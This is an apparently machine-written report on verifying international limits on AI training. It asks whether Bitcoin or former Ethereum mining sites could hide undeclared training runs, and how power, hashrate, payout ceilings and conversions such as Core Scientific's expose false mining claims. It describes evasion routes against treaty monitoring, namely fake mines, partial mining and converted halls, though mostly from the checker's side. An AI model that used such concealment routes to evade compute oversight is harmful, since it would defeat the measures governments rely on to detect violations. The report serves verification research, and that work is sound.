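# Cryptocurrency mining sites and their conversion to AI hosting as cover for AI training

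## Why a Bitcoin mine can look like an AI training site

Cryptocurrency mining is the computation that maintains the shared ledger of a currency such as Bitcoin and earns new coins for whoever performs it. Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over weeks or months of computation. Both use large buildings full of specialised chips that run day and night, and the largest sites of either kind draw hundreds of megawatts. Since 2022 many mining companies have also moved into AI hosting, supplying the building, power and cooling, and sometimes the chips, for a customer's AI work. A site's history as a mine therefore doesn't reliably show what it is used for now.

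People outside a company usually have little reason to check its claim that a site's electricity goes into mining. That would change if governments agreed to limit AI training, because a site with a lawful reason to draw 100 MW would be a convenient place to train a model without declaring it.

### Limits on training, and why electricity is a signal

Researchers who fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI have proposed international agreements that would cap or license large training runs. They usually state the cap in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses size as an admittedly crude proxy for danger because AI safety is too poorly understood to support a more direct test. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would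 ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states are more likely to accept rules if they can detect violations, and that they need to do so before the violator gains a meaningful lead. They describe ten methods, five of which a state can use without the suspected state's permission. One of these five is energy monitoring, in which a state measures the energy that reaches a data centre, converts it into an approximate number of operations, and compares the result with the limit. Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

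Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips usually used as the unit of comparison in this literature, need about 10 MW. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. The same cluster would take nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed limits, but a 500 MW site full of H100s would take about two months. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site using them would need less time at the same power.

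Looking for power use could help find AI chips that supply-chain tracking misses, since chips draw power wherever they run. Scher and Thiergart make a reasonable case for tracking the chips instead, because few companies make them and because several modest data centres can share one training run without any of them showing up as a large load. Koopmanschap and Barten also think governments could track new chips from the factory, but chips already in private hands when an agreement began would be harder to trace. By their figures, researchers can name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and about a million might remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. Someone would have to find those chips where they are installed.

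### How mining works

Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper. Anyone can add the next block of transactions to the ledger if they attach a proof of work, a number that is hard to find but can be checked instantly. The number shows that someone has probably performed a certain amount of computation.

Miners search for that number by repeated guessing. A miner gathers pending transactions into a block and adds a guess, called the nonce. The miner then puts a summary of the block, including the nonce, through SHA-256, a fixed procedure that turns any data into a 256-bit number called a hash. Nobody knows a way to predict the hash without carrying out the procedure. If the hash is below a target determined by the network's rules, the block is valid and the miner broadcasts it. If it is above, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and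 the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes the same test as a search for a hash that begins with enough zeros, which is how a very small number looks when written out in full. Anyone can check the winning block by repeating the one successful hash.

With a target T, each guess succeeds with probability T/2^256, so a block takes 2^256/T guesses on average. There is no shortcut, and past failures don't make the next guess more likely to succeed. Hashrate is the number of guesses a machine, a site or the whole network makes per second. Difficulty measures how low the target is. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the network adjusts the difficulty so that a block is still found about every ten minutes, however many machines have joined or left. According to the Congressional Research Service, the network's daily average hashrate in March 2026 ranged from 840 to 1,600 EH/s, where 1 EH/s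 is 10^18 guesses per second. At 1,000 EH/s, a block takes about 6 × 10^23 guesses. Whoever finds a block currently receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus the users' fees, through the block's first transaction, called the coinbase transaction.

At those odds, a single machine making 100 TH/s (10^14 guesses per second) on a 1,000 EH/s network would wait about 190 years for a block. Small miners therefore join mining pools, which combine many miners' work and divide the rewards. A pool gives each member a much easier target than the network's, and a hash that meets the easier target is called a share. Shares that miss the network's target are worthless to the network, but members send them to the pool as evidence of work. Shares are as quick to check as blocks and far more frequent, so the pool can estimate a member's hashrate by counting them. If a share takes D guesses on average and a member sends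 N of them in t seconds, the hashrate is about N × D/t, with a relative error near 1/√N, or about 1% for ten thousand shares. The pool pays the member according to this estimate.

Shares are unusually good evidence for checking a mining claim because a stranger can verify them, and a smelter produces no comparable stream of numbers. But a share is evidence only that someone did the hashing somewhere. Linking it to a particular company or building (attribution) takes other evidence. A checker also can't tell from a share how much electricity the hashing used. The Congressional Research Service repeats an example in which 14 TH/s can come from one Antminer S9, a mining machine that draws 1,372 W, or from more than half a million PlayStation 3 consoles drawing 40 MW. To compare hashrate with a power bill, the checker has to know which machines did the hashing.

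A Bitcoin ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) can only compute the SHA-256 hash, whereas a GPU is a programmable parallel chip that can mine some currencies and also train and run AI models.

### What the size of a load reveals

A power company can easily spot a 10 MW customer. Knowing what the customer does with the electricity is harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten say plainly that the size of a load does not identify it as AI. Data centres draw a high, nearly flat load at all hours, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. Mines are the hardest of these to tell apart from an AI data centre because they are also buildings full of computers.

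Mines of the relevant size are common. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 American mining sites and had maximum demand figures for 101 of them, which total 10,275 MW (*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, 2024). Koopmanschap and Barten cite that total as the combined capacity of all 137. The 101 sites average about 100 MW, ten times the load of the 10,000-chip cluster. The operators of two sites at a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, estimate that each could need up to 500 MW.

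Grid operators have little reason to distinguish Bitcoin mines from AI training sites. The Texas grid operator treats both mines and data centres as large loads. In December 2025 it was tracking requests for about 226 GW of large loads, 73% for data centres and 9% for mines, according to the Congressional Research Service. Draft reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation put both in a single class. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that the rules would cover "computational loads" of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections.

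Some mines hardly appear in grid data. Miners look for cheap power, and the EIA found them beside gas wells, next to a nuclear plant and on the sites of old power stations. According to a New York state draft report summarised by the Congressional Research Service, 11 mining operators in the state had a combined demand of about 7.7 TWh, and about a fifth of it came from generators on their own sites. An undeclared AI site with its own generator would not show up on a utility's meters either, but generators are normal at mines, so having one is not a reason for suspicion.

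How a site's power use changes over time is a little more informative. Many miners switch off when electricity is expensive or when the grid operator pays them to, so a Texas mine's load during a heatwave is less flat than the load Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to mines. A site that never cut back would be unusual for a mine, though it might only have a fixed-price electricity contract.

Satellite images can help distinguish data centres from ordinary buildings, but that is a different problem from checking a mining claim, because an operator who claims to mine has already admitted to having the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Cooling equipment explains the difference. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or large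 chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW one fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW boundary rests on this one analysis, as they acknowledge, and assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

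### The official count and the abandoned survey

The EIA published its count of 137 mining sites in February 2024 and has not replaced it. The Congressional Research Service was still using that count in April 2026.

The figure was provisional. The EIA assembled its list, the best public register of American mines, from trade publications, company reports, news articles, web searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress, and the capacities are largely what operators said they might use. As a cross-check, the agency worked from estimates of Bitcoin's worldwide consumption and put US mining at 25 to 91 TWh a year. The difference between those bounds equals about 7,500 MW of continuous demand, enough for 750 clusters of 10,000 H100s, so national totals cannot expose a single site that misreports what it is running.

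The Department of Energy, the EIA's parent department, requested emergency authority to run a survey, writing that it had consulted other federal agencies and found no authoritative source on mining's energy consumption. The White House budget office approved the request on 26 January 2024, and the EIA planned to collect mandatory monthly returns from February to July.

Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued over the Energy Information Administration (EIA) survey of cryptocurrency miners on 22 February. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit department of energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024) dates the settlement to 1 March. The government withdrew the survey and, as Utility Dive reported, agreed to destroy whatever data it had collected. The EIA planned to try again through ordinary public notice and comment,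 but two years later the Congressional Research Service found that it had made no further attempt to collect data on mining.

The agency has since turned to data centres. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies with data centres in the chosen regions (EIA, 2026). In April it told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), and it published a formal proposal on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, an estimated 1,400 respondents a year. The notice leaves open whether replies would be compulsory, and it is unclear whether a Bitcoin mine would count as a data centre. Even if it did, the EIA would publish only aggregates, so an outsider would learn nothing about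 a particular site from the results.

### Three situations to keep apart

No source cited here documents a case of AI training hidden behind a mining claim. Koopmanschap and Barten list mines among the loads that could be confused with an AI cluster, but they name no actual case. Wasil and colleagues warn that a violator might disguise a data centre as some other energy-hungry facility. The lack of known cases is little reassurance, since a successful disguise would leave nothing to cite, and until recently no one had much motive to attempt one or to look for one. Researchers can still study how well the available evidence works on related problems, and it helps to separate three situations that the phrase "fake mine" covers.

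An operator may claim that a site mines Bitcoin when it does no mining at all. This claim is the easiest to test because real mining produces shares, blocks and payouts, which an honest operator can show. If the operator of a 100 MW site cannot show any, the claim is very doubtful, though that does not establish what the electricity is used for.

A site may also mine while using part of its power for something else. Its shares and payouts would still be genuine, so they are weak evidence that the site only mines. The checker needs to calculate the site's unexplained power, which is its metered power minus the power used by its proven hashing and by overhead such as cooling. Small errors matter because on a 500 MW site, an uncertainty of 2% is 10 MW, enough to power an entire 10,000-chip cluster.

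At a converted site, the owner says openly that GPUs have replaced the mining machines. Since no one there claims to be mining, proof of work can't help show what the site is doing. It is still unknown whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference), and how large any training run is. An ASIC hall must replace its machines before it can run AI workloads, but a hall of GPUs that once mined a different currency may be able to keep the ones it has.

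## The end of Ethereum mining in 2022 and what became of its GPUs

Most halls that mined with GPUs mined Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, until it switched from proof of work to proof of stake on 15 September 2022. The pool F2Pool found the last mined block at 6:42:42 GMT, according to *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake* (2022). Under proof of stake, participants lock up at least 32 ether (the network's coin) as a deposit, and the software picks one of them at random to add each block, favouring larger deposits, so a faster computer no longer improves anyone's chances. Cambridge Judge Business School (2026) puts the network's electricity use at 7.87 GWh a year, an average of 0.9 MW.

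Ethereum's switch away from mining, known as the Merge, left millions of programmable GPUs without the work their owners had bought them for, a few weeks before ChatGPT set off a rush for AI hardware. At the scale of 100 MW, those GPUs are unlikely to be training models now, and an operator with a hall full of GPUs is unlikely to have a credible claim to be mining, but someone checking a mining claim cannot exclude either case.

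### The size of the fleet

Nobody counted Ethereum's GPUs, so most estimates start from hashrate. *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (De Vries, 2022) puts the network's hashrate the day before the Merge at about 871 trillion hashes a second. (An Ethereum hash takes far more work than a Bitcoin hash, so the two networks' hashrates aren't comparable.) Nvidia's RTX 3090 Ti, one of the fastest consumer cards, made 132 million hashes a second, so supplying the whole network would have taken 6.6 million of them. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) calculates 9.5 million for the slower RTX 3080 and gives 20 million GPUs of all ages as a more likely total. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* starts from spending instead, and estimates that the $15 billion bought about 14.2 million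 GPUs between late 2020 and early 2022, at the average card price of the time.

Estimates of the fleet's power draw differ far more, from 0.42 to 9.2 GW. De Vries gets the lower bound by assuming that every miner used the most efficient machine on sale, the Jasminer X4, an ASIC built for Ethereum's hashing algorithm. That bound is surely too low, because the X4 had been out for less than a year and GPUs did most of the mining. His upper bound is the most electricity that miners could have bought with their income.

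McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, estimates the network's power use by dividing its hashrate by the efficiency of the hardware and adding allowances for power supplies, cooling and grid losses. He finds a peak of 3.3 GW in May 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6 GW, and his tracker showed 2.44 GW just before the Merge. Neumueller, in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin*, gives the same 2.44 GW from a model at Cambridge. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance took its corrections for power supplies and other rig components from McDonald. Digiconomist, a site that De Vries founded, estimated 8.88 GW from miners' revenue, but De Vries describes that figure as roughly the most power they could have afforded. An estimate near 2.4 GW has the best support because it rests on hashrate and measured hardware.

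To learn which cards miners were using, McDonald looked at the names they gave their machines on Nanopool, a mining pool. Around 8,000 names included the card's model, and a few gave its position in the building. Those machines averaged 0.38 MH/s per watt, somewhat worse than the benchmarks he had relied on. Such names could also help a checker, but miners choose them freely, and McDonald suspects large farms are less likely to reveal their hardware this way.

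### Where the machines went

Miners switched some of the GPUs to other coins straight away. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) found that, at the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's old hashrate had moved to 20 other coins that GPUs can mine. It converted each coin's hashrate into its Ethereum equivalent using benchmarks of 12 popular cards. The hashrate of Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot that kept proof of work, rose from 50 to 308 TH/s in eight days.

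The rush subsided within days because many more miners were dividing payouts that had hardly grown. By March 2023, revenue per hash was 87.7% below Ethereum's old level, and the hashrate still on the main alternatives equaled at least 12% of Ethereum's. Neumueller, who tracked four of the same coins, found that nearly 80% of the combined hashrate had disappeared. The two results are consistent because more than a third of the remaining hashrate in his count was already on those coins before the Merge.

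One forecast, made three days before the Merge, came close. In The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022), Ethan Vera of Luxor, which ran an Ethereum mining pool, expected other coins to have room for only about 100 TH/s. Kiffer and colleagues measured 116 TH/s more on other coins in March 2023 than before the Merge. Vera based his forecast on what the coins paid and what electricity cost, and the same reasoning can be used today to test a claim that a site is mining.

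It is much less clear what happened to the rest of the cards. Neumueller cites a flood of second-hand sales but admits to speculating beyond that. Hashrate Index had already recorded price drops of about 60% in the year to August 2022 for three of Nvidia's best-known cards. Some owners rented their GPUs out, and others presumably went back to playing games on them. De Vries points out that nobody can trace former mining devices to their new uses, so the Ethereum cards add to the untracked GPUs that a treaty inspector would have to worry about.

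The buildings may have been reused sooner than the GPUs. DSHR's Blog (2022) notes that Bitcoin's hashrate rose from about 222 to 273 EH/s after the Merge and argues that Bitcoin machines filled the empty racks. De Vries cites a report that between 250,000 and 500,000 new Bitcoin machines had been sitting unused for lack of rack space. The timing of the rise is consistent with this explanation, but worldwide hashrate doesn't show where the machines were installed. If this explanation is right, some sites replaced GPUs with ASICs within weeks while drawing similar amounts of power.

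### CoreWeave, Hive and Hut 8

CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, began as an Ethereum miner. According to Contrary Research, its founders got their first GPU in 2016 and started the company in September 2017, working from a garage in New Jersey. It was originally called Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025). It raised $1.2 million in February 2019 and began putting its GPUs to other uses, so it was already hosting AI work by the time of the Merge. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025), which draws on the company's stock-market filing, reports that $9.7 million of its $15.8 million revenue in 2022, or 61%, still came from mining, even though mining stopped in mid-September.

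Revenue then rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024, according to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*. At the end of 2024 the company ran more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres with over 360 MW of power, some of it at sites belonging to the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* reports 43 data centres and over 850 MW.

Old mining cards can't account for much of this growth. Depreciation on CoreWeave's technology and infrastructure, the yearly charge for its loss of value, rose from $11 million in 2022 to $101 million in 2023 and $843 million in 2024. The company attributes the increases to investment in its platform, including servers and networking equipment. By the end of 2024, it had raised $12.9 billion in debt commitments to expand. CoreWeave's experience with GPUs probably helped its AI business more than its old mining cards did.

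Hut 8 and Hive, two large listed mining companies, had GPUs to redeploy. Hut 8 spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021, according to McDonald, for a total of 1,600 GH/s, or about 0.2% of Ethereum's hashrate at the Merge. He gives their power as 4 GW, but the efficiency he calculates from it, 0.4 MH/s per watt, is only correct for 4 MW. Kiffer and colleagues report that after the Merge both companies expanded their ASIC mining and moved their GPUs to AI and other high-performance computing. Both also reported major losses, but coin prices had fallen so far by then that the losses are weak evidence of how the GPU business performed.

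Hut 8's 4 MW is less than half what a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs. Most of Ethereum's hashrate came from small-scale and individual miners, according to The Block, so a 100 MW hall of mining GPUs would have been very unusual even at the height of the boom.

### What each kind of chip can compute

A Bitcoin miner applies SHA-256 twice to each guess. The function consists of 64 rounds of additions, bit shifts and simple logical operations on 32-bit whole numbers. An ASIC's designers build those rounds into a circuit that turns a guess into a hash, then fit as many copies of the circuit as they can onto the chip. The chip receives a block summary and a target, and occasionally sends back a successful nonce. It stores little beyond the numbers it is processing.

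Training a model mostly means multiplying large tables of fractional numbers (matrices) and adding up the products. At each step the chip also has to read and rewrite the model's parameters, which may number in the billions. A SHA-256 ASIC has no circuits for multiplying fractional numbers, can't run other programs and has almost no memory, and new software can't change any of this.

GPUs can do both jobs because they have several gigabytes of fast memory and thousands of small arithmetic units that run whatever program the owner loads. They can also compute SHA-256, the hash function used in Bitcoin mining, but no longer profitably. Neumueller estimates that an RTX 3090 would take about two weeks to mine one cent of bitcoin. At the 280 W that McDonald gives for that card, the electricity would cost about $4.70 at $50 per MWh. An operator who claims to be mining Bitcoin with a hall of GPUs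 is therefore not describing a viable business.

Ethereum's designers chose a different kind of hash to keep ASICs from dominating mining. Xing (2025) describes the steps in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*. The miner's card first loads a shared dataset of about 4 GB into its memory. For each guess, it hashes the block summary and the nonce into a 128-byte value, uses that value to pick a page of the dataset, mixes the page in, and uses the result to pick the next page. After 64 such reads, the card compresses the value to 32 bytes and compares it with the target. Because each read depends on the one before, the card can't skip any, and its speed depends mainly on how quickly it can read from memory.

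Each guess in Ethereum mining required 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total. Nvidia's CMP 170HX can read 1,493 GB from memory per second, enough for at most 182 million guesses. Its listed speed is 164 million guesses per second, about 90% of that limit.

The design delayed Ethereum ASICs but didn't prevent them. ASICs such as the X4 can still mine Ethereum Classic, so a site may not run GPUs even if its operator says it mines an Ethereum-type coin.

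### Why old mining cards make a poor training cluster

The first difficulty in training AI on former mining cards is their limited memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient (the correction due to it) and some running averages. An 8 GB card can therefore hold a model of at most 500 million parameters, before counting intermediate results. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, would need at least 14 such cards. McDonald's figures from HiveOS, a program for managing mining rigs, suggest that 8 GB cards were common. In November 2021, the 8 GB RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia cards on the system, and the 8 GB Radeon RX 580 33% of the AMD cards.

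Splitting a model across many cards requires constantly moving data between them, which mining rigs aren't built to do. A mining card receives a few bytes of work and returns a few bytes of results, so rig builders economise on everything around it. According to McDonald, most of the hashrate came from rigs with about six GPUs, and a purpose-built rig could use as little as 20 W for all its other components. CoreWeave estimates that a cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fibre and 80,000 fibre connections. An inspector walking through the building could easily see the difference.

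Xing tested how well a mining card, the CMP 170HX, performs on AI work. Nvidia launched the card in 2021 for Ethereum miners. It uses the same chip design as the A100, a leading AI card of the time, with 70 of the A100's 108 processing blocks switched on. Nvidia kept the memory speed intact because Ethereum mining needs fast memory, but fitted only 8 GB and restricted much of the arithmetic.

In 32-bit arithmetic the card reached 0.39 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second), though its design suggests 12.63. Recompiling the test software to avoid one restricted instruction raised that to about 6.2. In the 16-bit arithmetic more typical of training, simple benchmarks came close to the theoretical 50 TFLOPS, but PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, managed only 6.3. Xing suspects that PyTorch handles 16-bit numbers differently and found no practical way to fix it.

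Xing also ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The card processed prompts at 14 to 45% of the speed expected from an A100 scaled down to the same number of processing blocks, even when the code avoided the restricted instruction. It did better at generating answers, which depends more on memory speed, reaching 39 to 78% of the expected rate and using about as much energy per word as an A100 would.

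These results are for inference, and Xing ran no training job, but the measurements allow a rough comparison with the 10 MW cluster of 10,000 H100s. Matching the cluster's 4 × 10^18 operations a second would take about 635,000 CMP 170HX cards at 6.3 TFLOPS each, and they would draw about 159 MW at their rated 250 W. Xing estimates from Nvidia's reported revenue that the company sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of these cards, but considers the estimate too low. Even if custom software reached the full 50 TFLOPS, matching the cluster would take about 80,000 cards.

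The card's link to its host computer is also slow, at roughly 1 GB per second. Sending the gradients for the 500 million parameters that fit in the card's memory would take about a second, and training repeats that exchange at every step. GPUs in a modern AI server could do it in a few thousandths of a second. Researchers have developed training methods that need less communication, so slow links hinder training but do not rule it out.

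The CMP 170HX is an extreme case because Nvidia deliberately restricted what it could do. Ordinary gaming cards, which made up much more of the Ethereum fleet, don't have the same restrictions, and the best of them have 24 GB of memory. A hall of those cards could run trained models or train small ones. But anyone who wanted to train a large model at a former Ethereum mine would be much better off replacing the cards, as CoreWeave's spending suggests. Former GPU mines still deserve attention because their buildings and power connections remain useful.

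### The most that GPU mining can cost

A claim of large-scale GPU mining also has to make economic sense. Together, a coin's miners earn its daily payout, which is the number of blocks mined that day times the reward and fees per block, at the market price. They can't spend more than that on electricity for long. If R is the payout in dollars per day and c is the price of electricity in dollars per MWh, the miners can sustain a worldwide load of at most R/(24c) megawatts.

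At $50 per MWh, one megawatt of power costs $1,200 a day. A coin that pays its miners $100,000 a day can therefore support at most about 83 MW of mining worldwide. An operator who claimed to be using 100 MW to mine it would be losing money even if the site collected every coin.

De Vries obtained his upper bound for Ethereum in the same way. Miners were earning about 13,000 ether a day, worth $22.1 million, which would buy 9.21 GW of continuous power at $100 per MWh. This is nearly four times the best estimate of what they used. The bound is high because it assumes that miners spend all their revenue on electricity, but they also have to pay for machines, buildings and staff, and most aim to make a profit.

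Mining payouts since the Merge have been far smaller. De Vries put Ethereum Classic's at about $0.5 million a day in late 2022. For March 2023, Kiffer and colleagues' measurements imply about 175 TH/s of Ethereum-equivalent hashrate on the five main GPU-mined coins: Ethereum Classic, Ergo, Ravencoin and two new offshoots of Ethereum. Neumueller's figures for Ethereum Classic suggest daily revenue of at least $2,000 per TH/s. Kiffer and colleagues report an eighth of Ethereum's old rate, which would be about $3,200. Miners of the five coins were therefore earning a total of roughly $350,000 to $550,000 a day.

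| Coins | Payout per day | Ceiling at $30/MWh | Ceiling at $50/MWh | Ceiling at $100/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $100,000 | 139 MW | 83 MW | 42 MW |
| Ethereum, just before the Merge | $22.1 million | 30,700 MW | 18,400 MW | 9,210 MW |
| Ethereum Classic, late 2022 | $500,000 | 694 MW | 417 MW | 208 MW |
| Five main GPU-mined coins, March 2023 | $350,000–550,000 | 486–764 MW | 292–458 MW | 146–229 MW |

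The market in 2023 had settled close to this limit. At Hut 8's efficiency of 0.4 MH/s per watt, 175 TH/s takes about 440 MW, near the top of the range at $50 per MWh. Most of the remaining miners must have had cheap power or newer cards, or been willing to lose money, which fits Vera's forecast that only those paying under $30 per MWh would survive.

Payouts follow coin prices, so a checker should repeat the calculation for the months in question. Ethereum Classic cuts its block reward by a fifth every five million blocks (a little over two years), so at an unchanged price it pays less now than in 2023. New coins can raise total payouts, including some, such as Pearl and Qubic, whose mining consists of AI arithmetic. A careful checker would add up the payouts from every coin the site's hardware could mine, or ask the operator to name a coin it mines.

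Suppose an operator had claimed in March 2023 to be mining with GPUs on 100 MW. At $50 per MWh, the electricity would have cost $120,000 a day, or 22 to 34% of the total paid to miners of the five coins. If a tenth of the power went to cooling and other overhead, the site would have produced about 36 TH/s, a fifth of the total hashrate. It would have been among the largest miners in the world on any of these coins, and its output should be easy to find in pool and block records.

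The number of cards would be just as hard to overlook. By McDonald's figures for typical and high-end rigs, 100 MW would power between about 290,000 and 730,000 mining GPUs. CoreWeave's GPUs need around 1.4 kW each, including supporting equipment, so 100 MW would power only about 70,000. If a 100 MW site that claims to mine has only about 70,000 GPUs, they are probably not ordinary mining cards.

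### Mining at a loss

An operator could reply that mining doesn't have to be profitable. Kiffer and colleagues found miners in online forums who had kept mining after the Merge because they expected prices to rise, wanted the heat for their homes or believed in the coin. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumes that miners won't switch off unprofitable machines immediately, so it averages its profitability threshold over 14 days. A site can exceed the ceiling for a few weeks.

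At 100 MW, a lasting loss is harder to explain. The electricity alone costs $43.8 million a year at $50 per MWh, and the site produces far more heat than a house needs. A company that expects a coin's price to rise can usually buy the coin for less than it would spend mining it at a loss. Someone has to cover the difference, and the site's accounts should show who does and why. A loss gives a checker good reason to ask for more evidence, though it doesn't prove that the site is training models.

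Subsidised power is a better explanation, because it raises the amount of power that mining revenue can cover. At $10 per MWh, a coin paying $100,000 a day could support 417 MW, and if the electricity is free, the calculation sets no limit. The checker should use the price the site actually pays, which a contract or tariff can confirm, and ask the operator to account for any unexplained discount.

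Neither answer changes how much hashing the site should be doing. A miner who loses money on every coin still produces shares and occasionally blocks, and cheap electricity doesn't slow a GPU's hashing. The operator of the 100 MW site would still have to show about 36 TH/s or explain which less efficient cards it was using.

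## Core Scientific's conversion from Bitcoin mining to AI hosting

A Bitcoin mine's ASICs can't train an AI model, so an owner who wants an AI tenant has to remove them and usually rebuild much of the surrounding infrastructure. Core Scientific, once one of North America's largest listed Bitcoin miners, has been doing this openly since 2024. It publishes quarterly accounts, so readers can compare its disclosures with what someone observing the sites from outside could have worked out without them.

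### From bankruptcy to AI landlord

Core Scientific began mining in 2017 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in January 2022. It filed for bankruptcy protection that December, heavily in debt after a sharp fall in Bitcoin's price. It had also paid more for electricity in 2022 than it expected, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). It kept mining during the proceedings and left bankruptcy in January 2024.

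A month later, Core Scientific signed its first contract with CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner that now rents out AI chips, for 16 MW at a site in Austin, Texas. The two companies signed a contract for another 200 MW in June. CoreWeave then used its options to lease more, bringing its total to about 590 MW by early 2025. The arrangement is a form of AI hosting called colocation, in which the tenant brings and runs its own computers while the landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and security.

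CoreWeave also offered to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, in July 2025 for about $9 billion in stock (Fortune, 2025), but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer. The rejection helped anyone studying the conversion, because Core Scientific still reports its mining and AI hosting separately, and a larger owner might have merged them into its own accounts.

At the end of 2025 the company had ten data centres in seven states, with grid connections totalling 1,426 MW. About 920 MW of that, including capacity still under construction, was for tenants' computers, leaving the rest for cooling, other overhead and reserves. The company was also running about 151,400 mining machines, some of them for customers, at a combined 17.9 EH/s. Mining still brought in most of its 2025 revenue.

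Nine months later, mining was a sideline. In the table below, the figures up to June are from Core Scientific's second-quarter results (2026). Those for September are from NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) and, for mining, from Ehsan's *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

| Quarter | Capacity billed to AI tenants at quarter's end | Colocation revenue | Revenue from its own mining |
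|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | Not reported | $10.6 million | $62.4 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | 225 MW | $77.5 million | $30.1 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 395 MW | $136.7 million | $21.5 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 485 MW | $215.4 million | $12.3 million |

CoreWeave rents all 485 MW, spread over five campuses. Core Scientific is testing roughly another 100 MW before handing it over, and expects to finish the last part, in Dalton, Georgia, by early 2027. The next tenant, the chip designer AMD, has leased about 530 MW at five locations for 15 years, starting in 2027.

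On 5 November 2026 the chief executive, Adam Sullivan, told investors that he expected the company to stop mining by the end of the year. Ehsan treats this as a statement of intent, because the written release gives no date and commits the company only to repurposing the remaining mines as circumstances allow. But the company has already made changing course expensive. In 2024 it ordered mining chips worth about 15 EH/s from Block, a payments company that also designs mining hardware, which would have nearly doubled its fleet. TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Pays $42M to Exit Block’s Bitcoin Mining Deal* (2026) reports that Core Scientific took a $41.9 million loss to cancel the order and no longer buys machines even to maintain its hashrate.

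### Mining at a loss to use up power

Core Scientific kept mining at a loss in 2026. In the second quarter, its own mining brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million, including $17.9 million for electricity and $9.9 million in depreciation. The first quarter was just as bad. In Core Scientific's *CORZ Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 6 May, the finance chief said the company was running the machines to help offset power costs it had already committed to by contract.

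Utilities increasingly impose such commitments. Customers who reserve a lot of power may have to post collateral, pay for a minimum amount of power each month and use a minimum share of what they reserved. Core Scientific writes that some utilities want to discourage "power banking", where a customer holds capacity without being ready to use it. An owner waiting for GPUs can meet these terms by leaving the old mining machines on.

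So a company can have a legitimate reason to mine at a loss for months, even at a large site. The loss has a limit, though. Core Scientific's mining revenue still exceeded its mining electricity bill by 10% in the first quarter and 21% in the second, so it was better off running the machines than paying for power it didn't use. A checker who finds a loss-making mine should ask to see the power contract and ask whether the owner is about to convert the site.

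### What a conversion keeps and what it replaces

The grid connection is the main part of a mine worth keeping. Core Scientific's largest connections are 394 MW at Denton and 300 MW at Pecos, both in Texas, and each of its sites takes power through a dedicated substation. A large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months from choosing the site to switching on, not counting the time to get a grid connection. A mine's owner already has the connection, the substation and the land.

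The first step in converting a hall is to take out the mining machines. Core Scientific sells them or retires them.

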